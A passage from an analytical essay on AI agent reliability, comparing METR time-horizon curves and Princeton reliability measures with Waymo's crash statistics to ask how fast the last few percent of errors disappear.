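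METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks do differ this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the model would succeed six times out of six on only 1.6% of tasks. So the value of k is weak evidence about how well agents repair their mistakes.

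### What the curves imply at 99%

The three curves are close together in the middle but far apart near 100%. The table shows each curve's predictions for a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 13 minutes | 9 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 1 hour | 17 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
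| Weibull, k = 0.49 | 1 hour | 6 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

The value 0.6 means different things in the two formulas, so the second and third rows are not fits to the same results. The last row uses the value of k that makes the Weibull curve agree with the logistic curve at both 50% and 80%. The Weibull 99% horizon is then about a third as long as the logistic one. Ord reports a wider gap, with the Weibull horizon a twentieth as long. The slope matters just as much as the choice of curve. With β at 1, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of about a quarter, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of six minutes instead of 17 seconds.

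Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, though the logistic curve fits slightly better. Ord concludes, with good reason, that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". For the people who attempted METR's tasks, Ord gives k as about 0.37. With that value, the Weibull curve predicts that people with a ten-hour horizon would fail 1% of tasks that take 0.4 seconds, and METR's data can neither confirm nor rule out that prediction.

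METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because, it explains, measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. By the 3/n rule, a model would have to complete about 300 different tasks of one length without a failure to show 99% reliability at that length. METR has only about 230 tasks across all lengths.

### How far the choice of curve matters below 99%

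In a March 2026 note, METR tested eleven other ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2, much less than the differences at 99%.

The note also shows that mistakes on trivial tasks can make a model look better on long ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. It then falls more slowly on long tasks too, where there are few data points to correct it. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon would have almost doubled, to more than two hours.

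One of the eleven alternative curves allows for such slips by capping success at 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail one in every 100 to 200 trivial tasks. Under that curve, success never reaches 99.9% on even the shortest task, so there is no 99.9% horizon. Whether models have such a ceiling is the same question as the one about the last few percent of errors. METR's data can't settle it, because the capped curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as the ordinary one.

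### Whether the 80% horizon keeps pace

If the 80% horizon stays at a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, models are becoming more reliable on shorter tasks as fast as they are gaining the ability to do longer ones. Ord reports that METR's original study found almost the same doubling time for both, 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 for the 80% horizon. He also notes that if horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, the hazard must be falling by that factor throughout the task.

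The figures for individual models look less steady. Those for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as reported by the LessWrong user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

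Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. At face value, reliability rose a good deal, but less than ability did. However, METR changed its set of tasks and corrected a statistical mistake between the first three rows and the last. The mistake had mostly shortened 80% horizons, especially for earlier models, so correcting it in the first three rows would probably show reliability falling further behind ability.

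But the last row depends on one model at the edge of what METR's tasks can measure. People's times on these tasks vary a lot, and METR estimates that allowing for this would change Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons to 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. The correction would also lengthen earlier models' 80% horizons, so it may not remove the whole decline.

The best evidence for a steady ratio comes from METR's comparison of curves. Curves with the same slope for every model, and therefore the same ratio, predicted left-out results better than any of the alternatives. The shared slope implies a ratio of about 0.19. If the ratio had halved in a year, giving each model its own slope should have improved the predictions, unless the data are too noisy to estimate those slopes.

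Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason not to read much into these ratios. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly the same for two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost steadily outside that range. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, so a ratio of 0.2 can mean a small gap in difficulty for one model and a large gap for another.

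The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

### What a longer horizon does for a short task

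The same curves give the error rate on a task of fixed length t. When t is much shorter than the 50% horizon h, the logistic error rate is close to (t/h)^β, and the Weibull error rate is proportional to (t/h)^k. Error on a short task therefore falls as a power law in the horizon. Under the logistic curve, each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in error, requires a horizon 10^(1/β) times as long.

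If β is 1, each additional nine of reliability requires a horizon ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. At 212 days per doubling, that takes a little under two years, which is also Ord's estimate under constant hazard. If β is 0.6, each nine requires a horizon 46 times as long, or 5.5 doublings, which takes a little over three years. The last nines on a ten-minute task would then come at a steady pace, but more slowly than one would expect from the growth of the 50% horizon. If β falls as models improve, each nine takes longer than the one before.

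This is again an extrapolation. Under a power law in the horizon, the error rate can approach zero, but the version of METR's curve with a 99.5% success ceiling keeps it at or above 0.5%.

### Real work inside AI companies

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that models are much less reliable on real work, using figures on internal work from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Extrapolating METR's trend to the same models, Naam gets horizons at 80% success that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend implied.

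Part of this gap may arise because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capability. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

A gap this large at 80% also needn't mean an equally large gap in ability. Suppose 15% of real requests fail regardless of length, because the instructions are unclear or a needed file is missing, and the rest follow the logistic curve with β at 0.6. The 50% horizon then falls by less than half, but the 80% horizon falls to a tenth of its length. If 20% of requests failed for such reasons, there would be no 80% horizon. To find out how much of the gap comes from agents' own errors, someone would have to read the failed requests, as with faulty benchmark questions.

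### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton reach a gloomier conclusion than METR, using a different measure. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded another 24 τ-bench tasks because of errors in the benchmark. Each model attempted every task five times. Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

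The twelve measures fall into four groups:

| Group | What Rabanser and colleagues measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats, and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
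| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

These measures are meant to be independent of accuracy. Robustness, for example, is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. A model whose accuracy falls from 40% to 36% when someone rewords the requests scores 0.9, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81%.

If a model solves a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², so a model that always fails gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds. The table is for a model with the same p on every task.

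| Chance of success | Outcome consistency | Chance that four attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.16% |
| 50% | 0 | 6.25% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 41% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 81% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 96% |

A model whose success rate rises from 20% to 80% makes a quarter as many errors and is about 250 times as likely to succeed four times in a row, but it is no more consistent than before. Along the way it becomes less consistent, because it sometimes succeeds at tasks it always failed before. This may help explain why smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

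### Whether the measures explain the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes from this separation. METR's horizon lengthens whenever a model fails less often, while the Princeton score is designed to leave out most of that improvement. The overall score also changes slowly because of how Rabanser and colleagues combine their measures. Outcome consistency counts for one-ninth of it, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 adds only 0.03. Resistance to tool failures and format changes counts for two-ninths, and most models were already close to the maximum on it. Another two-ninths depends on whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time, and an agent can complete every task without doing so.

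The test conditions may have favoured older models as well. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in models' word choice where they could, but reasoning models lack that setting and ran with their defaults. Newer models may therefore look less consistent than they would under equal conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough model will automatically be reliable. They agree that this is true at perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from it on realistic agent tasks. However, high accuracy guarantees high outcome consistency well before it reaches 100%. For a given accuracy, consistency is lowest when failures are spread evenly over the tasks, and even then it is 0.81 for a model with 95% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 99%. Once only the last few percent of errors remain, each tenfold cut in errors therefore removes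 most of the inconsistency that was still possible.

Agents that can solve a task often fail it on another run. In updated findings from Princeton, the gap between pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and pass^k (success in all k runs) is "substantial across all models". High accuracy on one wording of a request also doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on another. An agent could succeed 99% of the time with the benchmark's wording but only 90% with paraphrases, so users who word requests differently would see ten times as many failures. Models still vary widely in how well they handle paraphrases, though the newest generally do somewhat better.

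Progress has also been uneven, which bears on whether general scaling is enough. Calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual success) and safety have improved noticeably. Agents have become better at telling which of their own attempts have failed on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models are worse at it. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained deliberately for calibration and safety, but can't confirm it because the companies don't publish their training methods.

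The newest models may already be more consistent, at least on short tasks. In Google's test of elementary questions, GPT-6.2 Astra failed only seven times on prompts that it solved on other attempts. The Princeton formula then gives an outcome consistency of at least 0.99. But each of those prompts requires a single answer, while an agent on τ-bench has to complete a whole conversation, making database changes that it may not be able to undo.

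## Self-driving cars as a test of both views

Self-driving cars, the source of Karpathy's view of the last few percent, have a long public record. The first demonstrations date from the 1980s, and he mentioned to Patel one from 1986 at Carnegie Mellon University. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and Karpathy's faultless ride came in about 2014. The project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers.)

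*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo operated 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 US metropolitan areas by October 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) describes reported plans for further growth. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020, and their total had reached 271.3 million by June 2026.

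The six years between the ride and the Phoenix service are less surprising because one ride can prove little. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, a gap of three nines. A car with that crash rate would still complete a 30-mile demonstration without a crash about 91% of the time.

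### Crashes per million miles

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a human benchmark. The benchmark comes from police records in the counties where its cars operate and leaves out freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo's own crash figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

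The table treats each mile as one attempt. Counting ten-mile trips instead would take one nine off each figure in the fourth column but leave the last column unchanged.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's nines per mile | Lead over humans, in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 6.2 | 0.75 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 6.5 | 0.74 |
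| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 7.3 | 1.34 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 8.0 | 1.29 |

The last row is based on only three crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. The statistical method Waymo uses gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.002 to 0.032 such crashes per million miles, so the lead could be from 0.8 to 2 nines. The rate for any injury is far more certain, with an interval of 0.58 to 0.78, because it is based on about 183 crashes.

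Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare deaths separately. Human drivers have about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles on these kinds of streets. At that rate, a company would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash just to show that its cars were no worse than human drivers.

### What outside researchers found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for IIHS. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure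 of 82%.

The two comparisons agree much less about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. IIHS averaged crashes over the whole urban area and didn't add unreported ones, while Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense districts where people crash more. A measured lead over human drivers therefore depends partly on which drivers and streets the researchers choose for comparison.

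Teoh and colleagues note that the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating them doesn't make a car "safe". Their judgements relied on companies' accounts of each crash, which often lacked detail. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. But empty cars can't explain most of the gap, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

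### Whether the nines kept coming

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has barely grown since its early years. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. At 271 million miles, the reduction is 82%, a gain of about 0.05 nines. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, the reduction is still the 96% that *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* found at 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87 to 99%.

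Waymo kept adding cities and streets during this apparent plateau, so the cars were not doing the same task throughout. Its figures are running totals, so recent improvement changes them slowly. Waymo has also changed how it calculates the benchmark.

Many of the remaining crashes also aren't the car's own error. About 88 of the 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction is only 48%. Without them, the reduction in injury crashes would be 89% instead of 82%. Teoh and colleagues found that in 13 of 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, the other driver had run into the Waymo. They judged Waymo's car to be the main or possibly the main cause in only 10 of the 64 crashes they counted.

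Insurance claims also suggest that the car drives better than its total crash rate indicates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Other people's mistakes would cause some crashes even if the car drove perfectly, much as errors in a benchmark's answer key would lower a perfect model's score.

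### What more compute does for driving

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues measured how driving improves with scale. They trained 84 models on 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers. The models predict where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go over the next 11 seconds, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. The largest had 118 million parameters.

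Loss fell as a power law in compute, but a power law with a floor fitted the results significantly better. Baniodeh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the floor came from the unpredictability of traffic or from limits of the study, such as too little data or detail lost from the sensor data the models received. They also found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.63 and the best number of training examples as compute to the power 0.44, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents don't measure how fast failures fall.

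The models drove in a simulator where each action affected what happened next, a method called closed-loop testing. Each scenario lasted 30 seconds, and a model failed if it caused a collision or covered much more or less distance than the human driver had. As training compute increased, the number of failures fell along a power law with a floor. Nobody had to repair individual scenarios to get this improvement, which is what the smooth-curve view predicts.

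However, the compute budgets varied by only a little more than a factor of 100, and the failures were far more common than real crashes. The training segments average about a tenth of a mile, so at Waymo's current rate an injury crash would occur about once in 16 million segments. Even at the rate for human drivers, the whole training set would contain only about 21 injury crashes. A trend measured on everyday misjudgements may not hold for events that rare.

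*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that simulation results mostly followed power laws in the amount of training data, both overall and for individual manoeuvres. Results for reversing varied widely because the data had few examples of it.

### Repairing rare failures

Waymo also fixes individual faults, sometimes through a recall, which for a driverless fleet usually means a software update. In May 2024 one of its cars hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Waymo recalled all 672 of its vehicles, corrected the software that had underestimated the damage a pole could do, and updated its maps to mark the edge of such roads. The software correction was fairly general, since it applies to every pole.

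Errors around stopped school buses were harder to fix. In October 2025 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off. The school district in Austin reported many similar cases, including some after Waymo updated its software that November. Waymo issued a recall in December, but the district reported more cases in January 2026, and federal crash investigators opened a separate inquiry. The fault returned after a targeted repair, even though Waymo knew exactly what the car was doing wrong. Crash rates don't include such errors unless the car hits something.

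A third failure began in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation first, and so many did this at once that some sat waiting and blocked traffic. Waymo then began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed with less help. Each car had the necessary ability, but the failure came from thousands of requests arriving together, which would be hard to discover by testing one car at a time.

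These cases support the long-tail view's claim that some rare failures need individual attention. They don't show that most of Waymo's gains in reliability came from fixing failures one by one. Crash rates don't measure how much of the improvement came from those fixes and how much came from better general training.

### Making the task smaller

A developer can also cut the error rate by declining the hardest cases. Suppose 60% of a city's crashes happen on a tenth of the miles driven there. A service that avoids those miles cuts its crash rate by 56%, or about 0.35 nines, without driving any better.

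Waymo limits where its cars go and equips them with detailed maps. Bloomberg estimates that its service areas cover just over 310 square kilometres in Los Angeles and 900 in Phoenix (Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). During the IIHS study, its driverless cars stayed off freeways, and 48% of their crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The cities in Waymo's comparison also have little snow.

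The human benchmark removes part of this advantage because it covers the same counties and excludes freeways, but it doesn't adjust for the time of day or for every difference between streets within an area. The mix of streets can also make improvement look larger than it is. The difference between the June figures and those Waymo published through March 2026 implies about 27 injury crashes over the next 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, down from 0.71. But the benchmark for the added miles was also lower, at about 3.2 instead of 3.9. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore come from easier streets or a revised benchmark, and the rest could be chance.

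Remote assistance narrows the task in another way. A car can request information from a person when it is uncertain, much as a language model can answer "I don't know". This help can prevent a crash, but the crash rate doesn't measure how often cars needed it. Karpathy told Patel that he suspected humans are more involved than people expect, but that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

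Waymo is loosening the limits on where its robotaxis operate. It announced nearly 250 square miles of added coverage in five cities for a single week in October (Lambert, 2026). If the crash rate holds steady while the area grows, the cars have become more reliable, even though the published rate doesn't show another nine of reliability.

### How far the comparison carries over

Self-driving cars took so long partly because testing was slow. To show with 95% confidence that new software causes no more than 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a company needs to drive about 4.5 million miles without one. Waymo's driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in 2020, and at that rate the test would have taken 60 years. Waymo's 170-million-mile update reported 4 million miles a week, which would cut the test to about eight days. Simulation helps, but only if it includes the situations that cause real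 crashes. A language-model developer can run millions of test questions without a fleet or any danger to the public, although each question needs a reliable way to check the answer.

Failure also has worse consequences on the road. Teoh and colleagues write that a single crash was enough to shut down each of the driverless programmes at Uber and Cruise. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A chatbot developer can release a model with one or two nines of reliability and learn from users' complaints, though this is much riskier with an agent that can delete records or send payments.

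In other respects driving is the easier case, because the task stays much the same from day to day and a crash is usually easy to recognise. Language models receive requests on almost any subject, including kinds nobody anticipated, so their tail of rare cases may be longer. Companies can still narrow the work, for instance by letting an agent approve small refunds and pass the rest to staff.

Researchers have also tested scale less thoroughly in driving than in language. The largest model in Waymo's scaling study was smaller than Pythia-160M, one of the smallest language models in the experiments with repeated attempts. A driving model's size is also limited because it must react within a fraction of a second using the computer in the car. Waymo's years of work therefore can't settle Patel's objection that a generally trained model might need far less work.
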